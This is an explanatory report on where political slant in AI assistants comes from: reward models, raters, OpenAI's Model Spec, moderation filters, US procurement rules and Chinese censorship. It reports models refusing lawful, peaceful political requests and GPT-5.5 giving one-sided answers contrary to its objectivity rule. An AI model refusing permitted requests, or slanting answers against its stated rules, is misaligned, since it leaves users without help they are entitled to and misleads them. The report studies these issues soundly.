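On taxation, both groups slightly favoured the right-leaning statements, though the figure for the existing models is uncertain enough that they may have had no preference. GPT-5.5, by contrast, backed higher taxes on the wealthy in the Washington Post's test. OpenAI's reward models may differ from the open ones, or GPT-5.5's lean on taxation may come from another part of its training.

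Fulay and colleagues considered whether political content in the facts explained the slant. They found very little, about 2% in the set on misconceptions and less than 1% in the others. The slant still appeared when they removed this content before training.

Writing style might also explain the slant. If false statements contain "not" more often than true ones, and right-leaning statements do too, a reward model could learn to mark down the word and therefore right-leaning statements. To check, the researchers trained a very simple program on the same facts, using only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the slant for the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, so style probably explains much of that result. It did not do so consistently for the other three sets.

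The slant could also come from the base models. According to Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, models may already link truth with certain political views, and training on facts could strengthen the link. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suggests that a model may associate an expert's tone with left-leaning politics. A link in the base models would help explain why larger models leaned further, since they learn more associations from their training text. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

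Some left-leaning statements may score higher because they are more accurate, but this is a poor general explanation for the lean. Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, so a reward model that gives true statements higher scores should do the same for statements that say so. However, the models trained on facts leaned furthest left on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values.

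The test itself may also have been uneven if GPT-3.5 wrote more convincing statements for the left than for the right. When the researchers had a small Google model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. One right-leaning statement argued for parents' freedom to choose early education in language more typical of the left. Statements written by conservatives and progressives would make a better test.

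Several of these causes probably contributed. The study does show that a reward model can favour left-leaning statements even if no rater has judged a political answer. A developer could therefore hire a politically balanced group of raters and still end up with a slanted reward model.

### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle tested reward models against public opinion instead of pairs of statements, and the results look quite different. The study covered seven open reward models and 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Elle gave each model every question with each possible answer in turn and recorded the rewards. Elle then used the formula for raters' choices to convert the rewards into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey. A score between 0 and 1 measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of each of 60 groups.

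The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with household incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but were a worse match for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, or 0.83 when Elle compared only political parties.

One would not expect this if reward models simply copied the views of progressive graduates. However, the method may favour groups whose members disagree. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers to a question, its percentages will be nearly even, and therefore closer to those of a divided group than to those of a group in which almost everyone gives the same answer. That could be why the models poorly matched people with extreme views on both the left and the right.

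The two studies also measured different things. Fulay and colleagues measured which side's statements scored higher, while Elle measured how closely a whole set of answers resembled a group's. A reward model could give left-leaning answers a small but consistent advantage and still resemble a moderate group overall. Both studies tested UltraRM, so the choice of models does not fully explain why their results differ.

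For RLHF, the small advantage matters more than the overall resemblance, because the training multiplies differences in reward. Elle makes the related point that what a model learns depends on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on their absolute scores. The study by Fulay and colleagues therefore better indicates which way a reward model would push an assistant.

Elle also tried to correct the mismatch by telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as conservatives or women. This had very little effect, and the models usually matched a group better without the instruction. A developer who wants a reward model to represent more people would probably have to change its training data instead of its prompt. Elle collected most of the results in 2024, so newer reward models may respond better to such instructions.

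### What reward models inherit from pre-training

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a huge corpus and training it further on raters' choices. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, started as a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues examined how much the original model's leanings persist after this training.

Researchers tested ten leading open reward models, each based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they recorded the reward each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. Earlier work had used the same question to compare two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, while the one based on Gemma scored "Love" highest.

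To go beyond single words, the researchers used two word lists compiled by psychologists. One covers agency (individual achievement and ability), with words such as "success", and the other covers communion (relationships with other people), with words such as "family". Across 27 positively worded questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma reward models did. On 27 questions about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any reward training.

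They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training, and never closed. In a second experiment with another dataset, removing most of the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more. The gap between Qwen, a Chinese model, and each of the other two remained after 100,000. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

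OpenAI had more than 100,000 comparisons for InstructGPT, which might have been enough to remove much of what its reward model inherited. But many of the comparisons overlapped because they came from the same rankings. The experiments also used small models and measured only two kinds of value.

Those values are not left and right, since a preference for "freedom" could suit a libertarian, a civil rights campaigner or a gun owner. The study also used a list of moral words. On the positive questions, Llama reward models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists generally associate fairness and care more with liberals and the other three more with conservatives, so neither family of models fits one side. The study therefore shows that reward models can inherit values, but not that they inherit a left-leaning slant. Christian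 and colleagues connect their result to the unexplained slant that Fulay's team found, and inheritance is a reasonable explanation for it.

If political views carry over in the same way, the training text would influence the assistant twice, once directly through the probabilities the model had before RLHF and again through a reward model pre-trained on similar text. So if a model moves to the left during RLHF, researchers can't attribute the whole change to the raters. Some of it may come from associations that the reward model learned in pre-training and that the raters' choices never corrected.

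Researchers could use Christian and colleagues' method to separate the influence of the pre-training text from that of the raters if they scored political statements instead of single words. They could test the influence of the text by training reward models from different language models on the same raters' choices. To test the influence of the raters, they could train copies of one language model, some on conservative raters' choices and others on progressive raters' choices.

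### When models write the examples and grade the answers

Language models now do some of the work that InstructGPT's contractors did. OpenAI, for example, used earlier models to generate some of GPT-6 Astra's training data. Some developers use a language model in place of human raters, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

An older model can pass a slant to a newer one by writing example answers for it or by grading its answers. If the older model writes most of its examples about taxes from one side, a newer model that imitates them will do the same. If the older model grades answers instead, its preferences replace those of the human raters in the reward formula. A single grading model can apply the same preference across a million comparisons, whereas human raters disagree with each other.

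The effect could grow over several generations of models. Suppose graders prefer answer A 53% of the time and beta is 5, so the first model gives A 65% of the time. If the next model first learns to imitate those answers and then gets the same training, it will give A 77% of the time, and a third will give it 86% of the time. This is an extreme case, because developers also train new models on other text and can change the graders.

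There is little direct evidence that political slant passes between models in this way. The closest is an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, who trained reward models on 4,000 true and false statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers had told the two models to avoid politics, but the reward models still leaned left, probably because of how the statements were phrased. Checking AI-written examples for political opinions would therefore not catch every slant. The experiment does not show that GPT-4 or Gemini passed on their own opinions, and the reward models were much smaller than OpenAI's current models.

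Synthetic examples could also reduce a slant. A developer can have a model write thousands of equally strong answers for both sides, much more cheaply than human writers could. The result would depend on the developer's instructions and on how carefully people checked the answers.

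## OpenAI's written rules and its moderation filters

OpenAI gives written instructions to the people and models that produce its training examples. It also runs moderation filters, which check text for hate, violence and other unwanted content. The instructions and filters work at different points and can cause different kinds of slant, though critics of ChatGPT sometimes treat them as one system.

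Written rules shape what the model learns during post-training. A moderation filter scores messages and answers, and affects what the model learns only if developers also use it to clean training text.

If a user asks for a joke about women and ChatGPT declines in its own words, it probably learned to do so in training. If the product removes the text or shows a warning, a filter is the more likely cause. In UnHerd, the writer Brian Chau blamed content filters for ChatGPT's reluctance to state some politically awkward facts in 2022, but training could have had the same effect.

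### From reviewer guidelines to the Model Spec

In February 2023, after users complained about political bias, OpenAI published part of the guidelines for its reviewers, the people who rated possible answers. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) says that reviewers "should not favor any political group" and calls any biases that emerge anyway "bugs, not features". The guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to more general ones, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. OpenAI also held weekly meetings to answer reviewers' questions, so the written guidelines were only part of what they learned.

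The guidelines were dated July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's release. According to Fortune (2023), a section on "culture war" topics named abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. ChatGPT could give a user an argument for using more fossil fuels, and timboucher.ca (2023) quotes the instruction to do so "without qualifiers". But it was not to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, though it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

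Without the rule, a reviewer who worries about climate change might prefer a response to the fossil fuel request that gives two reasons for burning more gas and then three paragraphs on global warming. A reviewer who follows the rule should prefer one that makes only the case the user requested, for example by saying that gas is reliable and helps poor countries grow. After enough such ratings, the model would tend to leave out the warning. The rule is neutral only if reviewers also apply it to arguments for using less fossil fuel.

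These instructions did not make ChatGPT neutral. In January 2023, David Rozado gave it 15 political orientation tests, and 14 classified its answers as left-leaning. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) also reports that ChatGPT mostly answered that it had no political orientation when he asked directly. Nothing in the guidelines OpenAI published suggests that it told reviewers to favour the left, but it published only some of them, and the rest could have been less balanced. The slant could also have come from the training text or the reviewers' own judgement.

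OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024 and based parts of it on documents it had already used for RLHF. It intended the draft to guide researchers and raters, and was working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. OpenAI's announcement included the headings "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The second could conflict with honesty, since correcting a false belief means trying to change someone's mind. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, a copy of the draft, explains that fixed rules are not the right tool for controversial topics, for which OpenAI used defaults instead.

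In January 2025, OpenAI removed the statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that a spokesperson said objectivity was still a core part of the company's approach. OpenAI kept objectivity as a default in the next version of the Model Spec, published a month later, and explained it in more detail.

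The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec introduced a section called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that models should not steer users with an agenda, and should be willing to explore any topic from any perspective unless doing so would cause significant harm. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the Spec's statement that refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda. Under this rule, ChatGPT can still decline to give its own opinion on abortion, but it should not refuse to discuss the topic.

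### Who can change the default

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec gives each rule one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can override rules at the first two levels. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can change rules at the other three, and users can change those at the last two. Even a hint can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing.

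Objectivity is a user-level rule, so only an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI says defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The table shows how this applies to fossil fuels.

| Situation | Answer the rules call for |
|---|---|
| A user asks whether the world should use more fossil fuels | The main arguments on each side |
| A user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels | The case for using more |
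| A user whose earlier chats suggest a job in the oil industry asks whether the world should use more | The main arguments on each side |
| A developer has told the model to argue for the oil industry, and a user of the developer's app asks the same question | The industry's case |

The last row matters for anyone testing OpenAI's models through another company's product, since a slant there may come from that company's instructions. OpenAI also limits what users and developers can request. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views in its list of rules that users cannot change. The model could write an essay in favour of gas, but not a set of messages designed to manipulate a particular group of voters.

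OpenAI rewrote the Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The treatment of politics changed little. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when a user asks but should otherwise be objective. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that it should not choose a viewpoint by guessing what the user prefers.

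Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. This could be a problem for political questions, where the hard part is often deciding whether a dispute is still open.

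### How closely models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, found that GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec 79% of the time on average, but did worse on the rule against political manipulation. That rule is about helping people manipulate voters, so the lower score does not show that the model leans left.

OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches unwanted behaviour. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. For example, it might learn to present both sides whenever a question contains the word "abortion", without learning to do so for a less familiar dispute.

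For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and found that their views matched the Spec about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often about its limits on political and other sensitive speech. OpenAI changed some rules in response.

The available evidence suggests that models lean less to the left when they follow the published rules more closely, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the rules caused the left-leaning answers. In the Washington Post's test, most of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, which usually breaks the rule on objectivity. OpenAI's own evaluation found less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, although it judged them by the Spec's standard of objectivity. The rules could still cause a slant in less obvious ways, for instance if OpenAI's staff treat a disputed question as settled when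 they write examples.

### How a moderation filter scores text

In December 2022, OpenAI's filter had seven categories: hate, threatening hate, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence and graphic violence. The filter learned from examples of each category that people had labelled. It gave new text a score between 0 and 1 in every category and flagged the text if any score passed a threshold.

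A difference in scores affects what the filter flags only when the threshold falls between the two scores. Suppose the filter gives "Women are dishonest" a hate score of 0.6 and "Men are dishonest" a score of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the sentence about women, while a threshold of 0.3 would flag both and 0.7 would flag neither. A company can therefore reduce unequal treatment by moving the threshold, but it will block more harmless text or let more abuse through.

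OpenAI also used artificial examples to train the filter. UnHerd quotes a paper by the filter's developers, Todor Markov, Chong Zhang and colleagues, who filled in templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a demographic group, such as Latinos, and as safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. This trains a filter to treat an insult as hateful only when it has a certain kind of target, so the choice of groups for the templates could strongly affect which insults it flags.

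Chau objected that such a filter might flag true statements. The World Values Survey, for example, finds that people in some countries describe themselves as more selfish than people in other countries do. Chau found no sign that the developers were overt partisans and thought the filter reflected the idea of "protected classes" in discrimination law. OpenAI's policy, as Fortune quotes it, prohibits content that promotes hate "based on a protected characteristic".

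### Rozado's test of the filter

Rozado tested the January 2023 version of the filter with sentences that differed only in the group they insulted. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates, which gave 6,764 sentences for each group, and recorded the filter's hate score for each sentence. The filter often flagged a sentence about one group but not the same sentence about another. On average, it gave higher scores to insults about women than about men, about liberals than about conservatives, and about Democrats than about Republicans.

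Rozado reports the average scores only in bar charts, but his statistics show how much the groups mattered. Whether a sentence was about women or men explained 7.8% of the variation in scores, equivalent to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The choice among eight labels for people on the left or right explained 6.6%, and the choice among four labels for the two parties' members and voters explained 2.4%. Most of the remaining variation presumably came from the adjectives and templates, since some insults are much worse than others. The gender gap is large enough to affect many decisions near a threshold, but the party gap is fairly small.

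Rozado also ranked 78 group names by their average score. In the table, a rank of 1 would mean the highest hate score.

| Left-leaning name | Rank | Right-leaning name | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 47 | Right-wingers | 69 |
| Left-wing people | 49 | Right-wing people | 59 |
| Liberals | 58 | Conservatives | 66 |
| Leftists | 61 | Rightists | 70 |
| Democrat voters | 67 | Republican voters | 76 |
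| Democrats | 72 | Republicans | 77 |

In all six pairs, the filter was stricter about insults against the left. It was more lenient with insults against either side than with those against most ethnic and religious groups. It was strictest about insults against disabled people, followed by Black people and then gay people, and most lenient about insults against wealthy people.

Rozado argues that the filter usually gives more protection to groups that the left sees as disadvantaged. He notes that the political groups do not fit this pattern, and that the filter did little to protect elderly, poor or less educated people. Other parts of the ranking do not fit it well either. White people ranked just above Native Americans, and straight people ranked above Chinese people.

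Chau's explanation, which is based on protected classes, fits more of the list. Race, religion, disability and sexual orientation are protected characteristics in American discrimination law, while wealth, education and party usually are not. This would explain why insults against white or straight people scored higher than those against poor people. It does not explain why women ranked 21st and men 51st, since the law protects both, or why the filter was stricter about insults against Democrats than against Republicans.

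The filter's rankings also depended on which word was used for a group. "Blacks" ranked 2nd and "African americans" 19th, although the two names largely refer to the same people. One likely reason is that "blacks" appears more often in racist writing, so the filter learned to associate it with hate. Women may have ranked above men because the labelled examples contained more abuse of women. A filter can pick up such patterns without anybody deciding that one group deserves more protection.

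Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, so the gaps do not depend on a few odd words. But these simple sentences resemble the templates OpenAI used in training and are unlike most online abuse, which contains slurs, threats and context. The gaps could therefore be smaller in real messages. OpenAI's February 2023 post about political bias discusses its model and reviewers but not the moderation filter.

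The moderation filter's unequal scores probably have a narrow effect on ChatGPT's politics. A product can use the scores to block a text, warn the user or close an account, which could make jokes and insults about some groups harder to produce and discourage blunt discussion of immigration or gender. But a hate filter is not designed to flag either side of an argument about taxes, so it cannot explain why ChatGPT favours one of them.

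### How raters' politics affect labels

A filter also learns from the judgement of the people who label its examples. Sap and colleagues, in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), asked a politically mixed group to rate how toxic posts were. More conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to label anti-Black language as toxic but more likely to label posts in African American English as toxic.

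A company that hired mostly liberal raters would therefore tend to get a filter that catches more anti-Black posts and wrongly flags fewer posts by Black writers. Many people would call that a better filter, but it would still reflect the raters' outlook. The study does not show how liberal and conservative raters judge insults about each other, which is needed to explain Rozado's results on Democrats and Republicans. It also examined associations between beliefs and ratings, so a rater's age or background could explain part of the difference.

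A filter can also pick up a slant from the language model it is built on, as Feng and colleagues showed in an experiment with hate speech classifiers. Rozado describes OpenAI's filter as a model from the GPT family, so it could have acquired a slant from its training text before it was trained on labeled examples.

### Whether a harmless and honest model must lean left

Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that no change in rules or raters could remove the leftward lean without making models worse. AI companies generally train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and he thinks that honesty and harmlessness favour the left.

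Hagendorff argues that the goal of harmlessness leads companies to prevent hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and that these aims rest on progressive ideas of inclusion and fairness. Models trained to be honest reject false claims about climate change and vaccines, which are more common on the far right. Companies do not tell models to respect authority, loyalty or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. He concludes that a model trained in this way must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against safe and honest AI.

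**Is avoiding harm a left-wing value?** Hagendorff relies on research by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who found that liberals give most weight to harm and fairness, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives care about harm too, so the difference is one of emphasis. A rule against helping someone build a bomb favours neither side. Few voters of any party would object to the red lines in OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, which cover terrorism, child abuse, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance.

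Hagendorff also cites studies that link left-leaning governments to lower military spending, less inequality and better public health. The studies mostly show correlations, and the choice of outcomes favours his conclusion. A conservative might measure harm by crime or economic growth, or argue that a weak army makes war more likely. Even if left-leaning governments reduced harm overall, that would not settle which side a chatbot should take on a particular tax.

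Conservatives define harm differently on many issues, which is a more serious problem for the argument. Someone who opposes abortion believes it kills a child, while someone who supports abortion rights believes a ban harms women. Both want to prevent harm. A supporter of the death penalty may want to protect future victims, while an opponent may be concerned about people who were wrongly convicted. An instruction to be harmless does not settle these disputes until somebody decides whose harm counts and how much.

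Hagendorff is more convincing about the people who make those decisions. If a company tells raters to mark down exclusionary content, they may penalise a religious argument against same-sex marriage, which a conservative would see as an expression of faith. If raters and rule-writers share a progressive idea of harm, the model will probably learn it. But the lean would then result from how companies interpret harmlessness, so a different interpretation could reduce it.

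OpenAI's interpretation has become narrower in some respects. OpenAI made intellectual freedom an explicit principle of the Model Spec five months before Hagendorff listed free speech among the conservative values that AI companies neglect. In one example OpenAI highlights, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the rules, the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. Tobacco causes a great deal of harm, so a model that put avoiding harm before everything else would not behave this way.

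Honest answers favour the left on some questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, if the false claim is more common on the right. On other questions, an honest model should disagree with the left. For example, most economists doubt that rent control makes housing more affordable in the long run, and an honest answer would mention this to a user who supports rent control.

Fulay and colleagues found that reward models leaned left after training on facts. Hagendorff cites this result and suggests that the likely reason is scientific consensus on subjects such as climate. But the models leaned furthest left on labour unions, so scientific consensus explains too little of the pattern.

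OpenAI asks its models to be fair on questions where legitimate disagreement exists. A model can describe both sides of the death penalty debate and still refuse to help a user plan a murder. Hagendorff says that genuine neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. That would be true of a model that stayed neutral about everything, including slavery, but OpenAI's rule is more limited.

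Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a test for this kind of neutrality, which he calls maximum equal approval. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage who approve should be the same on both sides. An answer that 80% of the left and 50% of the right consider fair would fail, and one that 70% of each side consider fair would be better. If only 20% of each side approved, approval would be equal but too low.

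Stray's definition works better for abortion than for vaccines. If many people on one side believe something false, a model may have to choose between their approval and the truth. In other disputes, one side regards the other's position as harmful in itself, and there may be no answer that gets high approval from both. Hagendorff's argument is strongest in these cases, but they do not include most questions about taxes, policing or the size of government.

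Existing models also suggest that "inevitable" is too strong. Google trains Gemini to avoid harmful content, yet Gemini nearly always gave both sides in the Washington Post's test, while GPT-5.5 seldom did. A shared goal of harmlessness cannot explain that difference. A harmless model can therefore treat both sides fairly in the answers people read, although a defender of Hagendorff could reply that it may still have left-leaning preferences that appear only when a tester forces it to choose.

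Training a model to lean right is also easy. Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to fine-tune one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, along with reworded versions of the questions. He wrote or selected answers that supported traditional families, low taxes, patriotism and a strong military. The result, RightWingGPT, consistently leaned right on tests not used in training. He did not measure whether it also became less honest or more willing to help with dangerous requests, as would follow from Hagendorff's argument. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning three copies of one model, one to lean left, one to lean right and one to stay neutral, and then giving them the same tests of accuracy and safety.

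## Laws and government pressure on AI companies

OpenAI writes its own rules, but governments can influence them. A legislature can forbid certain content, an agency can refuse to buy models that don't meet its standard, and officials can demand a company's records. These pressures give a company reasons to rewrite its rules, instruct its raters differently or adjust its filters, though they don't directly change the training text.

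A law's penalties can affect a model's political slant as much as its wording does. A country might fine a company whenever its model incites hatred against immigrants, but never when it refuses a harmless request. The company could then reduce its risk by making the model refuse some lawful arguments for lower immigration too. This would tilt the answers to the left, even if the law didn't mention any party. A penalty for "woke" answers could tilt them to the right if a company removed accurate statements about discrimination to avoid being penalized.

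### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The truth-seeking condition requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality condition requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

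Under this definition, the ban covers only intentional partisan judgements, so it doesn't apply to the unintended slant that a lopsided corpus or a group of like-minded raters can produce. A company might even keep a deliberate slant if it disclosed the slant, because the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by publishing a model's hidden instructions, specifications or test results.

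The definition's examples are also one-sided. DEI is the only dogma it names, and the order counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI covers. An accurate summary of research on unconscious bias could therefore meet the first condition and still seem to an official to breach the second. In an NPR report (Allyn, 2025), the technologist Neil Sahota raised a similar problem, asking whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as political.

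If a model breaks these conditions, the vendor has a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then cancels the contract because the problem remains, the vendor must pay for removing the model. The order does not apply to the public version of ChatGPT, but it could affect that version's answers if OpenAI retrained one model for all its customers instead of giving government users separate instructions.

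### From the order to the contracts

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told federal agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees those agencies. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt, the types of output that filters restrict, and the results of bias tests, such as tests on pairs of political prompts. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

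Agencies then had to turn the principles into contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) told its staff to include them in new purchases of language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a clause in February 2026, revised it in June and issued a final version that autumn. The clause's wording on neutrality changed considerably between versions.

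| Document | What it requires on ideology |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as DEI", and no intentional partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can see them |
| Vought's guidance, December 2025 | The same, without the mention of DEI |
| GSA draft, February 2026 | Mentions DEI again, and drops the exception for judgements that users request or can see |
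| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, with no ban on partisan judgements |

The February draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in one respect. Read literally, it would have stopped vendors from building in partisan judgements even if they disclosed them. It would also have let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without showing vendors the tests, which would have given vendors a reason to avoid anything an official might consider ideological.

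Companies objected that nobody could promise what the government wanted. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that language models produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate. It asked the government to require commercially reasonable efforts instead, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a contractors' coalition that said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", because many resell models they did not build.

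GSA largely gave way on the wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the final clause. But the government kept its right to test for unsolicited ideological content and can suspend a model at any time. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but a formal rulemaking has yet to follow.

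The executive order remains in force, and other agencies can use stronger terms than GSA's. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo stating that compliance with both principles is mandatory and giving Pentagon buyers template contract language. A company that sells to both GSA and the Pentagon may therefore have to meet two different neutrality standards.

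### What OpenAI did

OpenAI has a growing federal business to protect. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported the company's plans to put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's AI platform. In September, the General Services Administration agreed to a deal giving federal employees OpenAI's models at half price, according to *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees* (McGreevy and Mizell, 2026).

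OpenAI did not fight the order. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reports the company's view that its existing work on objectivity already made ChatGPT consistent with the order. In October 2025, OpenAI published its bias evaluation, which opens by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear at the time how a company could comply. Two months later, Vought's guidance listed vendors' own bias evaluations among the evidence that agencies could request, so OpenAI already had an evaluation it could provide.

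A vendor can also lose federal business for reasons unrelated to its model's political slant. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes how the government told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it. Trump called Anthropic a radical left, woke company during the dispute, although it was not about the model's answers on subjects such as tax or abortion. Other vendors could reasonably conclude that a political reputation puts their business at risk.

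### Letters from legislators and a state

Official inquiries have so far produced more requests for records than findings. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked OpenAI and other technology companies for records of any contact with the Biden administration about restricting lawful speech in AI products. That July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the rankings as possible consumer deception, which is a poor fit because a ranking of presidents is largely an opinion.

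Democrats have pressed the companies in the opposite direction. In letters sent in July 2025, Senator Ed Markey called the executive order unconstitutional and urged AI companies to fight it. He argued that Republicans mistake fact-based answers for bias.

A demand for records can influence a company even without a penalty, because answering it costs money and attracts publicity. OpenAI could most easily avoid another letter like Bailey's by training ChatGPT not to rank presidents, which would make it more cautious but not necessarily more balanced.

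### European duties

Several European laws affect ChatGPT, but none prescribes a view on taxes or abortion. EU countries must make it a crime to publicly incite violence or hatred against people because of their race, religion or ethnic origin. These laws were written for human speakers, and it is less clear how they apply to text that a model writes for one user. Discrimination law mostly applies to whoever uses ChatGPT's answer, such as an employer who asks it to rank job applicants.

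The Digital Services Act requires owners of very large search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content, discrimination and harm to elections. These duties apply once the European Commission designates a service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. The AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of the most powerful models, and its preamble lists "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the risks.

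These duties could push answers to the left if OpenAI interpreted discriminatory content broadly and trained its models to avoid lawful criticism of immigration or of a religion. There is little evidence that this has happened. Studies of ChatGPT's slant have compared languages, prompts and model versions, but a difference between English and Swedish answers does not show that European law had an effect. To detect one, researchers would need to ask the same question in the same language from different places, such as Dublin and Boston. Even that test would miss any change OpenAI made for users everywhere.

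American purchasing rules might make better evidence available. Vought's guidance lets agencies ask vendors what they changed in a model to comply with another government's regulations, but it does not require agencies to publish the replies.

### Refusals under an authoritarian government

China regulates answers much more directly. Since August 2023, it has required AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' refusals follow the priorities of Chinese censors. According to earlier research, those censors care more about stopping people from organising than from criticising.

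The researchers wrote 216 lawful, peaceful political requests as if from an ordinary citizen. Half asked for help organising others, for example in a petition drive or a strike, and the rest asked for help with solitary research and writing. Half supported a government policy and half opposed one. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or fictional places, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused when asked in English.

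| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in fictional places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

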